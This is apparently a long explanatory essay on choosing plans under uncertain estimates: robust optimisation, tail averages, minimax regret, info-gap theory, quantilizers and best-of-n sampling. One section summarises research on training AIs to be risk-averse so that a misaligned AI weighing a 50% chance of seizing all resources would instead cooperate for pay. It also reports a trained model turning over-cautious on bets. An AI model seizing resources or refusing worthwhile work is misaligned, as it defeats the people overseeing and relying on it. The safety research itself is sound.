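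The two parts can also have different weights. People who dislike unknown odds more than known ones, as in Ellsberg's urn, would penalise the second part more heavily. Bäuerle and MacKay found that such investors generally hold less of the risky assets, even when they can learn about the true returns over time. In *Alpha as ambiguity*, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2013) modelled an investor who chooses once, and also found that a stronger dislike of unknown odds reduces the investor's exposure to the asset whose odds are unknown.

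In this case, shrinkage lowers the return the farmer should expect but doesn't change the split. With the earlier prior, the weight is 0.26 for both crops. The estimated difference between them shrinks from 2 points to 0.53 points, and the variance of each estimate shrinks by the same factor. These two changes cancel, so the share is still 0.5 + 4/g.

Variance is an imperfect measure of risk because it counts unexpected gains as well as losses. Suppose someone offers the farmer a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning an amount equal to the whole budget. The ticket adds 0.01 to the expected return and 0.0099 to the variance. At g = 10, the score falls by about 0.04, so a farmer following the rule would refuse the ticket even though it cannot lose money. The farmer would accept it under any utility function that rises with wealth, however concave.

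In 1969 the Norwegian economist Karl Borch argued that nobody can consistently rank investments by mean and variance alone, as *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) recounts. Bäuerle and MacKay regard the rule as a good approximation to maximising utility. The approximation fails for the lottery ticket because its outcomes are very lopsided. For the two crops, whose errors follow a normal distribution, the rule agrees exactly with a concave utility function.

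### Risks missing from the model

A risk-averse calculation can only account for the spread of outcomes it includes. Thorp gives an example with shares in Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. Suppose the shares have an expected return of 20% a year and a standard deviation of 15%, and the investor can borrow at 6%. The Kelly rule recommends holding shares worth (0.20 − 0.06)/0.15² = 6.2 times the investor's own capital, using borrowed money for the rest.

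The model behind this figure assumes that prices move smoothly, so the investor can always sell in time. In October 1987, American share prices fell by more than 20% in a day. At 6.2 times capital, a 20% fall would cost the investor 124% of their capital. The risk-averse rule allowed this holding only because the model gave such a fall no probability. If the model had given it any, expected log wealth would have been minus infinity for every holding of 5 times capital or more.

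An even more extreme case comes from a company whose portfolio Thorp helped review in 1997. With unlimited borrowing, the calculated optimum was to hold shares worth about 20 times the company's capital, so a 5% fall would have wiped out that capital. The estimates used 63 months of data from a long rise in the stock market. Thorp said following this plan would be foolish, and the actual proposal limited borrowing to an amount equal to the company's own capital.

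Hidden costs cause the same problem. Suppose the first crop damages the soil, which reduces its true return from 10% to 6% without affecting the farmer's estimate. A farmer who maximises expected return plants only that crop and earns 6% on average. A risk-averse farmer with g = 20 still gives it 70% of the budget and earns 6.6% on average. The second crop alone would have earned 8%. Splitting the budget helps slightly, but only because the second crop happens to have a higher true return.

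Risk aversion can also make a hidden cost worse. Suppose instead that a pesticide makes the second crop's return more predictable but pollutes a river. If the return's standard error falls from 5 points to 2, a farmer with a g of 20 increases the crop's share from 30% to 52%. A farmer who cares only about the average would not plant it at all. A risk-averse criterion would also accept the siren worlds discussed earlier if inspection made them look certain as well as excellent.

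Risk aversion also doesn't reliably correct the optimizer's curse. If the farmer has to choose a single crop from 100 with equally precise estimates, the penalty for variance is the same for all of them, so the farmer picks the same crop as before and its estimate is just as inflated. When precision varies, the penalty does favour the more reliable estimates. The earlier plans A and B had estimates of 10 and 8, with standard errors of 6 and 2. If those estimates are percentage returns, the mean-variance rule favours B when g exceeds 12.5. Shrinkage also favoured B, without any risk aversion.

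### The price of caution

A chooser who becomes more risk-averse to make up for a poor model gives up value whenever the model is right. With g = 10, the gambler stakes only about 2% on the 60% coin and achieves about 19% of the best growth rate. Thorp notes that the smallest possible bets minimise the chance of ruin but also the expected gain.

Raising g reduces every risk in the model, including those the chooser understands well. Variance penalises good and bad surprises alike, while the worst-case and tail criteria in the next section focus on bad outcomes.

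### Training AIs to be risk-averse

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) proposes concave utility as a safety measure for AI. The paper considers an AI that has developed unintended goals and has a 50% chance of seizing all the world's resources. If it valued every unit of resources equally, it would cooperate only if offered more than half of the total. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs to value each extra unit less than the last, so that a modest payment would be enough.

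Their preferred utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. It has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that wealth does not affect the choice between gambles. With α = 0.01, an even chance of $100 is always worth about $38, however rich the AI is. Utility can never exceed 1, so an enormous prize adds almost nothing to a few hundred dollars. The AI would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

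Too much risk aversion would create a different problem. With α above about 0.07, the AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating. A much smaller α would leave it nearly risk-neutral in ordinary decisions. At α = 0.000001, a sure $1,000 is worth about as much as an even chance of $2,001. Yet a payment of about $3.94 million would still outweigh the gamble on the universe.

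Critics object that useful work often requires taking risks, for example when an AI runs a large company or tries to solve a hard research problem. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would be risk-averse only about its own resources. Hedge-fund traders are usually risk-averse about their own money, and their employers design bonuses that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money. Employers could design similar rewards for AIs.

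This reply is convincing where someone can measure the results, but in much safety research nobody can, so a bonus rewards whatever looks good to the person paying it. Thornley and MacAskill suggest using audits and delaying payment until people can judge the work. They also accept that a risk-averse AI devoted to human welfare might refuse a worthwhile instruction because of a tiny risk of catastrophe, and they advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation.

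The training might also not work when it mattered, since developers can safely offer an AI only small gambles. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on low-stakes choices and tested it on hypothetical choices with astronomically high stakes. The model chose the safe option about 70% of the time, up from 2% before training. Zhang and colleagues consider this too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe.

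Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models to adopt a risk-averse character from a written description. The character was meant to accept clearly good bets as well as avoid bad ones. Training made the models more risk-averse, but one of them became over-cautious on every bet close to the point where an agent with the intended utility function would be indifferent.

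## Choosing for the worst case or the bad tail

Criteria that focus on bad or disappointing outcomes require the chooser to supply a range of errors, a probability distribution or a target, depending on the criterion. Under some of these criteria, the farmer splits the budget between the two crops, while under others the farmer still puts all of it into the first crop.

### The worst-case criterion

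The worst-case criterion needs no probabilities, only a set U of possible states of the world, called the uncertainty set. If f(a, u) is the value of plan a in state u, the rule is

choose the plan a that maximises the minimum of f(a, u) over all u in U

The result is a plan and a value that is guaranteed as long as the true state is in the set. The statistician Abraham Wald adapted this rule from John von Neumann's theory of games. Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, describes it as a game in which the chooser picks a plan and "Nature" then picks the state that is worst for that plan.

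The rule can be extremely cautious. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, imagines someone who finds four envelopes and may open only one. The first holds 10, 20, 300 or 786 Australian dollars. The second holds one of six amounts ranging from $2 to $500 million. The third holds $201 or $202, and the fourth holds $200. Someone following the worst-case criterion would open the third envelope, because it has the highest guaranteed minimum, $201. The second envelope would be worth about $110 million on average if its six amounts were equally likely.

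Planning for the worst case differs from believing a single gloomy forecast, because the worst state can differ from plan to plan. An online essay, *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, gives an example with two states and three plans. The first plan pays 7 in the first state and 5 in the second, the second plan pays 4 and 8, and the third pays 9 and 1. Planning for the worst case favours the first plan because its lowest payoff, 5, is the highest of the three. Someone certain of the first state would pick the third plan, and someone certain of the second state would pick the second plan.

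Suppose the farmer thinks each crop's true return could be up to 5 percentage points above or below its estimate, independently of the other. The first crop then returns at least 5% and the second at least 3%. With a share x of the budget in the first crop,

worst return = 5x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + 2x

This is highest at x = 1, so the farmer still plants only the first crop. Both crops can have their worst outcomes at the same time, so every plan loses 5 points in its worst case and the ranking of the plans doesn't change.

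If the second crop's return could vary by only 2 points either way, its worst return would be 6%, and the farmer would plant only that crop. The plan would switch from one extreme to the other because the worst return is still a straight line in x.

### Robust counterparts

Uncertain numbers also appear in constraints, such as the amount of water each crop needs. The robust counterpart of a planning problem applies the worst-case criterion to the objective and the constraints together:

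maximise t, subject to: the objective is at least t, and every constraint holds, for all u in U

Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski base robust optimisation on three assumptions. The planner must fix the whole plan before learning the true data, is responsible for the outcome only if the data fall inside a chosen uncertainty set, and cannot tolerate any constraint violation when they do.

The counterpart seems to require checking infinitely many cases, but for simple sets the worst one is obvious. In the earlier water example, the constraint was 2x + y ≤ 150, where x and y are the amounts spent on the two crops. If either crop's need could be up to 5% higher, the worst case has both at their upper limits, and the constraint becomes

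2.1x + 1.05y ≤ 150

The best plan spends about 42.9 on the first and 57.1 on the second, for an expected gain of 8.86, compared with 9 for the fragile plan. The protection therefore lowers the expected gain by about 1.6%, a somewhat larger reduction than the repairs to the NETLIB problems caused.

The robust plan can also fail, but it takes a larger error. It uses all the water when both needs are exactly 5% higher than assumed, so it fails if they are 6% higher. Enlarging the set lets the plan withstand larger errors. Ben-Tal and colleagues compare this to an engineer who makes the bars of a railway bridge 30–50% thicker to allow for inaccurate models and rare conditions.

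The main alternative is a chance constraint, which requires the plan to work with a stated probability, such as 99%. It is usually less cautious, but it needs a probability distribution. Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that planners often have to guess this distribution, because estimating one for many related quantities can take an unrealistic amount of data. Plans with chance constraints are also usually much harder to compute.

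They add that a probability may mean little to someone who faces a risk only once. A regular lottery player enters hundreds of draws, but each person plays the "pension fund lottery" only once. People make many different one-off decisions over a lifetime, though, and good and bad luck can partly balance out across them, which weakens the argument. It is more persuasive for a pension, where one bad result could outweigh everything else.

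### A budget of uncertainty

In a constraint with 100 uncertain numbers, independent errors will almost never all reach their limits in the harmful direction. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim addressed this in *The price of robustness* (2004). Their method allows only a limited number of coefficients, Γ, to be fully wrong at once. If coefficient j has the estimate aⱼ and a largest error âⱼ, and no variable xⱼ can be negative, the constraint becomes

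a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + (the largest total of âⱼxⱼ over any Γ of the coefficients) ≤ b

Γ is the budget of uncertainty. Setting it to 0 gives the original constraint, and setting it to n protects against every coefficient being wrong at once. A fractional value allows for one more coefficient being partly wrong.

With Γ = 1, the farmer guards against a 5% error in one crop's water need, whichever error would do more damage. Here that is an error in the first crop's need, so the plan matches the earlier one for an error in that crop alone, about 45.5 and 54.5, with an expected gain of 8.91. The farmer recovers about a third of the expected gain that full protection gives up.

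If the errors are independent, symmetric and within their ranges, the chance of violating the constraint is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). With 100 uncertain coefficients, Γ = 31 keeps this chance below 1%. With 10,000, Γ = 304 is enough, which is only 3% of the number of coefficients. For two coefficients and Γ = 1, the bound is 78%, which is too weak to be of practical use to the farmer. The bound also fails if a common cause, such as a drought, pushes all the errors in the same direction.

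### The shape of the uncertainty set

The farmer can apply the same budget to the crops' returns. With Γ = 1, the two shortfalls can add up to at most 5 points, and the most damaging case puts all 5 on the crop with the larger share:

worst return = 8 + 2x − 5 × (the larger of x and 1 − x)

The worst return rises by 7 percentage points per unit of x below x = 0.5 and falls by 3 above it. The best plan is therefore an even split, with a worst return of 6.5%.

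More protection does not always mean more diversification. The even split is best when Γ is between 0.4 and 1.6, and outside that range the farmer plants only the first crop. Below 0.4, the possible errors are too small to outweigh the first crop's higher estimate. Above 1.6, both crops can fail almost completely together, so splitting no longer helps.

A round uncertainty set limits the combined error, as in the earlier robustness calculation. Suppose the limit is one standard error, or 5 points. The most damaging error is then shared between the crops in proportion to the amounts planted, which gives

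worst return = 8 + 2x − 5√(x² + (1 − x)²)

The gain from moving more of the budget to the first crop equals the added loss when

2 = 5(2x − 1)/√(x² + (1 − x)²)

The solution is x = 0.5 + 0.5√(2/23), or about 0.65. The farmer puts about 65% into the first crop and has a worst return of about 5.6%.

Independent ranges form a square on a graph of the two errors, and the extreme plan is still chosen because the square includes the corner where both crops do as badly as their ranges allow. The round set and the budget with Γ = 1 exclude that corner. With a round set, the share also changes gradually as the set grows. If the combined error could be at most 0.4 standard errors, the farmer would still plant only the first crop, and with a very large limit the split would approach 50:50.

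All three sets have the same estimates and the same largest error for each crop. They differ only in which errors can occur together, so a farmer who knows each crop's range still needs to know whether the same weather or pests affect both crops.

### The tail average

The tail average, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average outcome over the worst share α of cases. Calculating it requires a probability distribution and a chosen α. If a plan has 100 equally likely outcomes and α = 0.1, its tail average is the average of the lowest ten. The rule is to choose the plan with the highest tail average.

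A quantile, by contrast, does not measure how bad the outcomes below it are. Suppose one plan returns 8% in 19 years out of 20 and loses 20% in the other, while a second plan always returns 5%. The 10% quantile is 8% for the first plan and 5% for the second, so choosing by that quantile selects the first. In a typical 20-year period, the worst tenth of the first plan's years consists of one at −20% and one at 8%, which average −6%. Choosing by the tail average therefore selects the second plan, although the first has the higher overall average, 6.6%.

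For a normal distribution, the formula is

tail average = mean − k × standard deviation, where k = φ(z)/α

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the α quantile, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For the worst tenth, z is 1.28, φ(z) is 0.1755 and k is 1.755. If the errors in the farmer's two estimates are independent and normal,

tail average = 8 + 2x − 1.755 × 5√(x² + (1 − x)²)

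This is the formula for a round uncertainty set, with a limit of 1.755 standard errors instead of one. The best share is x = 0.5 + 0.5√(2/75), or about 58%, and the average return in the worst tenth of cases is about 2.9%.

| Worst share averaged | k | Share in the first crop |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0 | 100% |
| Half | 0.80 | 69% |
| One tenth | 1.755 | 58% |
| One hundredth | 2.67 | 55% |

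When the average covers all cases, the rule maximises expected return. As the share of cases shrinks towards zero, the rule approaches the worst-case criterion. The farmer plants only the first crop when the average covers more than about 77% of cases.

The tail average can also be seen as a worst case over probabilities. Averaging the worst two of ten equally likely forecasts gives the same number as letting an opponent choose the least favourable weights for the forecasts, with no weight above 50%. The tail average therefore gives some protection against wrong probabilities, but none against a disaster missing from the list of forecasts.

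Someone using the mean-variance rule can end up rejecting a free lottery ticket. Someone using the tail average never will, because the ticket doesn't make any outcome worse. But the tail average depends on the part of the distribution with the least data. In a 300-month record, for example, the worst 1% is three months.

### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a less pessimistic alternative to Wald's rule. The Mighty Maximin essay defines the regret of a plan in a given state as

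regret(a, u) = (value of the best plan for state u) − f(a, u)

The rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Like the worst-case criterion, it needs a set of possible states but no probabilities.

With independent ranges of 5 points, the first crop's true return is between 5% and 15% and the second's is between 3% and 13%. The farmer's regret is largest in one of two cases:

- The first crop returns 15% and the second 3%. The farmer should have planted only the first, and loses 12 points on the share given to the second, so the regret is 12(1 − x).
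- The first crop returns 5% and the second 13%. The farmer loses 8 points on the share given to the first, so the regret is 8x.

Raising x reduces the first regret and increases the second. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens when 12(1 − x) = 8x, or x = 0.6. The farmer therefore puts 60% into the first crop, and the largest possible regret is 4.8 points, compared with 8 points for planting only the first crop.

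The worst-case criterion led to the extreme plan for the same ranges because it depends only on the case in which both crops do badly, where the first is still the better choice. Regret is largest when one crop does well and the other badly, so the regret rule splits the budget whenever the second crop might turn out better. If each range were 1 point or less, the second crop could not do better, and the farmer would plant only the first.

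Minimax regret can also favour much riskier choices than the worst-case criterion. In the envelope example, the second envelope might hold $2 while the first holds $786, so opening the second risks a regret of $784. Opening any other envelope risks missing nearly $500 million, so opening the second minimises the maximum regret.

A well-known objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose plan A returns 10% in a wet year and 4% in a dry one, and plan B returns 6% and 7%. The largest regret is 3 points for A and 4 for B, so the rule picks A. If we add plan C, which returns nothing in a wet year and 12% in a dry one, the largest regrets become 8 for A, 5 for B and 10 for C, and the rule picks B. This switch makes sense for a manager whose employer will compare the result with every missed opportunity, but C's existence gives a farmer who cares only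 about income no reason to prefer B to A.

The table scores four ways of dividing the budget by each criterion, in percentage points.

| Criterion | 100% in the first crop | 65% | 60% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 10.00 | 9.30 | 9.20 | 9.00 |
| Worst return, independent ranges | 5.00 | 4.30 | 4.20 | 4.00 |
| Worst return, budget of Γ = 1 | 5.00 | 6.05 | 6.20 | 6.50 |
| Worst return, round set | 5.00 | 5.61 | 5.59 | 5.46 |
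| Average of the worst tenth | 1.23 | 2.82 | 2.87 | 2.80 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 8.00 | 5.20 | 4.80 | 6.00 |

The three mixed plans are nearly equal when judged by the round set or the tail average, and each is clearly better than planting only the first crop. A farmer who uses either rule can therefore choose whichever of the three is most convenient.

### Protecting the worst item or the worst several

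A plan with many parts raises a similar choice, between limiting its single most exposed part and limiting the average of several. Bienstock and Sisson (2026), in *De-risking solutions to optimization problems*, study plans that concentrate too much in a few places. Their method starts from the cheapest plan and looks for one with a lower value of

cost + Θ × impact

where impact measures the concentration or risk and Θ sets how much it counts. The method aims for a large fall in impact at a small extra cost, and can sometimes prove that no such plan exists.

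In one small example, a planner sends 100 units of goods through a network in which an opponent can halve the capacity of any two links. The cheapest plan can lose 45 units. The method found a plan that loses at most 35 and costs 1.8% more. It also proved that no plan costing at most 1% more could bring the loss down to 31.5 units, so the planner knows that further protection will not be cheap.

A larger example involves delivering many goods over 44 time periods. The cheapest plan put about 45% of the shipped weight into ten of the more than 10,000 possible combinations of route and time. The organisation involved considered this risky because a single local accident could destroy many valuable items. The revised plan reduced the ten largest shipments to about 27% of the weight and raised the cost by 8.3%.

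Bienstock and Sisson used models of electricity grids to compare ways of measuring impact. The cost is the expense of generating power, and the risk is the heat in each transmission line, roughly its resistance times the square of the power flowing through it. A rule that counts only the hottest line ignores any cooling of the others, so it gives four lines with heat levels of 10, 9, 9 and 9 the same score as four with 10, 3, 3 and 3. Averaging the two hottest lines would give scores of 9.5 and 6.5.

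On a grid with 30,000 nodes and about 35,000 lines, they compared three revised plans:

| What the plan limits | Extra heat allowed for | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| The hottest line | The heat of any five lines may double | 0.56% |
| Average of the ten hottest lines | None | 0.66% |
| Average of the five hottest lines | A round set of proportional increases | 0.88% |

The hottest line was about equally hot in all three plans, and much cooler than in the cheapest plan. The other lines were cooler in the two plans based on averages than in the third. In the plan based on the five hottest lines, the highest heat level was 0.33, which six lines exceeded in the cheapest plan.

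Bienstock and Sisson consider the plan that limits only the hottest line the least attractive of the three. The plans also differ in cost and in the extra heat they allow for, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. The plans based on averages cost slightly more, which may explain part of their advantage.

The choice of grid model also made a large difference. These plans come from a linear approximation that electricity markets use. On the larger grid, the methods reduced their own measures of risk by 40–50% in that approximation, but by only 21–29% when Bienstock and Sisson applied the same restrictions in a more accurate model. A plan that is robust to the errors in its uncertainty set can therefore still lose much of its protection because the model is simplified.

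The same method repaired a fragile plan of the kind found in the NETLIB library. In a test problem with 17 variables, a 1% error in one coefficient could make the original plan violate a constraint by 57.5% of the required amount. The revised plan cut the worst such violation to 4.2% and made the objective 1.1% worse.

### Meeting a target under the widest range of error

A chooser who can't say how large the errors might be can instead ask how large an error each plan would survive. Ben-Haim calls this approach robust satisficing, and the wider theory info-gap decision theory. *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2000) presents the approach as a version of Herbert Simon's satisficing.

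The chooser supplies an estimate, a required return and a family of uncertainty sets U(h), which grow around the estimate as h increases. A plan's robustness is the largest h for which the plan gives at least the required return everywhere in U(h). The rule is to choose the most robust plan.

For the farmer's crops and round sets measured in standard errors,

robustness = (8 + 2x − required return) / (5√(x² + (1 − x)²))

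Sniedovich's 2007 paper solves a problem of this form. If both estimates exceed the requirement, the best plan divides the budget in proportion to the surpluses. With a requirement of 5%, the surpluses are 5 and 3 percentage points, so the first crop gets 5/8 of the budget, or 62.5%.

| Required return | Share in the first crop | Robustness, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 2.56 |
| 5% | 62.5% | 1.17 |
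| 7% | 75% | 0.63 |
| 8% | 100% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 100% | 0 |

Ben-Haim proves that robustness always falls as the requirement rises, and suggests using this trade-off to choose the requirement. A farmer who sees that lowering the requirement from 7% to 5% nearly doubles the robustness might accept 5%. A farmer who sets an ambitious requirement ends up with the extreme plan again, because only the crop with the higher estimate can meet it.

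Raising the requirement can also change which of two plans is more robust. Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, shows that this happens when the plan with the better estimated outcome is also more sensitive to errors. Under the round set, an even split is more robust than planting only the first crop when the requirement is below about 6.6%, and less robust when it is above that.

Under some conditions, the most robust plan is also the most likely to meet the requirement, even if nobody knows the probabilities. If the farmer's errors are normal and independent, the chance of returning at least 5% is about 88% with the 62.5% share and 84% with the first crop alone. Ben-Haim (2012) concludes that robust decisions are sometimes also likely to succeed.

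This result requires uncertainty sets that correctly describe how the size of the error varies from plan to plan. If the farmer used independent ranges when the errors were independent and normal, the rule would select only the first crop, and the chance of success would be 84% instead of 88%. The result also generally fails for two-sided requirements, such as keeping inflation neither too high nor too low, because a change that helps on one side can hurt on the other.

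### Is robust satisficing a worst-case rule?

Ben-Haim originally described info-gap theory as radically different from all other theories of decision under uncertainty. Sniedovich replied with a short proof that its robustness calculation is a case of Wald's rule. The proof lets the chooser pick both a plan and a size h, after which Nature picks the worst error in U(h). The score is

h, if the plan meets the requirement; minus infinity, if it does not

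The best worst-case score is then the largest h at which some plan always meets the requirement, which is what robust satisficing finds. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* adds that this is equivalent to an older measure, the radius of stability. Keel and Bhattacharyya used a similar idea to look for the smallest change in a controller's coefficients that would make a system unstable.

Ben-Haim's 2008 paper argues that the two approaches still differ in practice. The usual worst-case rule needs a largest possible error, which is often what people know least about, and it ignores whether the result is good enough. The two approaches can also recommend different plans. Suppose the farmer must choose between an even split and the first crop alone, and the combined error is at most one standard error. The worst-case rule picks the split, which guarantees 5.5%, while the first crop guarantees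 5%. A farmer who needs 7% would pick the first crop, because it tolerates an error of 0.60 standard errors and the split tolerates only 0.57.

The Mighty Maximin essay answers that such comparisons use a badly chosen worst-case model, one that fixes h in advance. Wald's rule doesn't require h to be fixed, and Sniedovich's version treats it as part of the choice. Sniedovich is right about the mathematics. Ben-Haim's practical point also holds, since many people find it easier to state the return they need than the largest error they could make. But the two inputs are closely related. If the farmer requires about 5.6%, the return that the worst-case rule guarantees under the round set, robust satisficing recommends the same 65% share.

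Sniedovich's more serious objection is that the theory is meant for severe uncertainty, in which the estimate at the centre of the sets may be very poor, yet it measures robustness only around that estimate. Nothing beyond the smallest error that breaks the plan affects the answer. A farmer would get the same recommendation whether the worst imaginable return was −10% or −90%. Sniedovich argues that if the estimate is reliable enough to justify this, the uncertainty is not severe.

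In Ben-Haim's account, robustness measures how wrong the analyst can be before the plan fails, but not how wrong the analyst actually is. He describes the measure fairly, but in doing so concedes much of Sniedovich's point. A plan that tolerates an error of 1.17 standard errors is safe only if larger errors are unlikely, which the analyst has to judge by other means.

Sniedovich says these objections first appeared in writing in 2006 and was still raising them in a later review of work on the theory (Sniedovich, 2022).

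The charge also applies to robust optimisation, which Sniedovich contrasts with info-gap theory and which is supposed to cover the whole range of possibilities. In the crop examples, the square and round sets are also centred on the estimates of 10% and 8%, and they protect the farmer only if those estimates are roughly right.

Sniedovich recommends repeating the analysis around other plausible estimates. If the farmer's first estimate were 6% instead of 10%, and the requirement stayed at 5%, the surpluses would be 1 and 3 points. The first crop would then get 25% of the budget instead of 62.5%.

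## Picking at random from the top share of options

Risk-averse and worst-case rules adjust the score for possible losses, but they still choose the plan with the highest adjusted score. If the score leaves out a serious harm, that plan may cause it. A quantilizer uses the score only to shortlist plans, then picks one of them at random.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's post announcing the proposal gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

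### How a quantilizer chooses

The rule has four steps:

1. Take a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option under ordinary, trusted behaviour. It might be how often people choose each option.
2. Rank the options by score.
3. Keep options from the top down until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last one would take the total above q, keep only the part of its probability that fits.
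4. Pick one of the kept options at random, after multiplying their probabilities by 1/q so that they add up to 1.

Suppose half the farms in a district grow wheat, 30% grow barley, 15% grow beans and 5% grow saffron. A farmer who uses these shares as the base distribution would choose each crop with the following probabilities.

| Crop | Estimated return | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
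| Saffron | 12% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Beans | 9% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 0 |
| Barley | 7% | 30% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Wheat | 5% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average estimated return | | 6.6% | 8.1% | 10.5% | 12% |

At q = 1, the farmer imitates the district. At q = 0.05 or less, the farmer always plants saffron, like a maximiser limited to crops that someone already grows.

### The limit on hidden costs

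Let D(a) be the base probability of option a, P(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative. The quantilizer either drops an option or multiplies its probability by at most 1/q, so P(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the options gives

average hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ k/q

where k is the average hidden cost under the base distribution. To use this limit, the chooser needs some idea of k but doesn't need to know which options are harmful.

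For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely options and one of them causes 1,000 units of hidden harm, so k is 1. A 0.1-quantilizer keeps the top 100. If the harmful option is among them, the quantilizer picks it 1% of the time, for an average harm of 10 units. A maximiser causes all 1,000 units if that option has the highest score. The limit of 10 applies only to the average, since any single choice causes either no harm or 1,000 units.

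A smaller q raises the average score but weakens the protection. If the scores of the 1,000 options are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the guarantees are roughly as follows.

| q | Average score | Limit on average hidden cost | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.14 | 93 | 7.1 | 85.9 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

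The guarantee is best at q = √(k/50), or about 0.14. If k were 50 or more, the farmer or program would do best to pick at random from the base distribution and ignore the scores.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on hidden costs achieves a higher average score. Suppose a rule makes some option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base. If that option carries all the hidden cost, the rule's average cost exceeds k/q. A rule that guarantees k/q must therefore cap every option's probability at 1/q times its base probability. Giving the top options as much probability as this cap allows produces the highest average score.

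The highest scores are the most suspect, so a chooser could discard the very top options too. In the example, keeping only ranks 11 to 100 would lower the average score to about 94.5. It would also raise the limit on hidden costs from 10 to 11.1, because 90 options would share the probability instead of 100. According to *Why Don't Quantilizers Also Cut Off the Upper End of the Distribution?*, cutting off the top can still be optimal if the chooser expects the score to become unreliable quickly enough towards the top.

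### When the score also leaves out benefits

The limit of k/q assumes that the score leaves out only harms. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) also considers omitted benefits. A plan's true value is then its score plus an omitted part, which averages at least −k under the base distribution. The rule with the best guarantee depends on how large the omitted harms and benefits of a single plan can be.

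| Omitted value | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of at most b, no limit on harms | Quantilizer | average score of the top share q − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
| Harms of at most h, no limit on benefits | Maximising or imitation, whichever guarantees more | highest score − h, or average base score − k |
| No limit on either | Imitation | average base score − k |

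Omitted benefits weaken a quantilizer's guarantee because the options it drops may be the beneficial ones. Suppose half of the 1,000 options have a hidden harm of 500 and the other half have a hidden benefit of 500. These cancel out under the base distribution, so k is zero. But a 0.5-quantilizer might keep only the harmful half and lose 500. MIRI lists as a known weakness that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

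If harms are limited but benefits are not, a quantilizer can have a worse guarantee than either maximising or imitation. With scores from 0 to 100, k = 1 and a maximum harm of 60 per option, maximising guarantees 40, imitation guarantees 49, and a 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 35. This is because every option the quantilizer keeps might have the maximum harm while the options it drops have large benefits.

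Carey also warns against rules that pick the single option with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to the demonstrations. If there are many options, each has a tiny base probability, so always choosing one raises its probability enormously. The possible loss then has no limit, however much weight the rule gives to similarity.

### Taking the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling multiplies the average hidden cost by at most n, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. This is because an option can be chosen only if it is among the n draws from the base distribution, and the probability of that is at most n times its base probability.

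Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that an option wins. If no two options have the same score, it is

Fⁿ − Gⁿ

where F is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than this option, and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. For the top-scoring option out of 1,000, F is 1 and G is 0.999. The best of ten draws is then this option with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or just under 1%.

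The table compares the two methods when there are very many equally likely options.

| | 0.1-quantilizer | Best of 10 | Best of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in any option's probability | 10 times | 10 times | 19 times |
| Average percentile of the chosen option | 95 | 91 | 95 |
| Chance of choosing from outside the top 10% | 0 | 35% | 14% |
| KL divergence from the base | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

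With the same cap of ten, the quantilizer chooses higher-ranked options on average than best-of-10, as Taylor's theorem on quantilizers implies. Best-of-19 matches the quantilizer's average percentile with a smaller KL divergence from the base distribution, but its cap is 19. The quantilizer is therefore the better choice if one rare option might account for most of the hidden harm.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives limits for a family of divergence measures, from KL divergence up to one that depends only on the largest increase in any option's probability. The limit for that last measure is ln n, which corresponds to the n-fold cap.

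Beirami and colleagues also showed that the formula Gao and colleagues used for the KL divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a variant, best-of-Poisson, in which the number of draws is random. If the average number of draws is m, no option becomes more than m times as likely as before. If scores are evenly distributed, the KL divergence is within 0.007 of the smallest possible for a given average score.

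### Experiments with random selection

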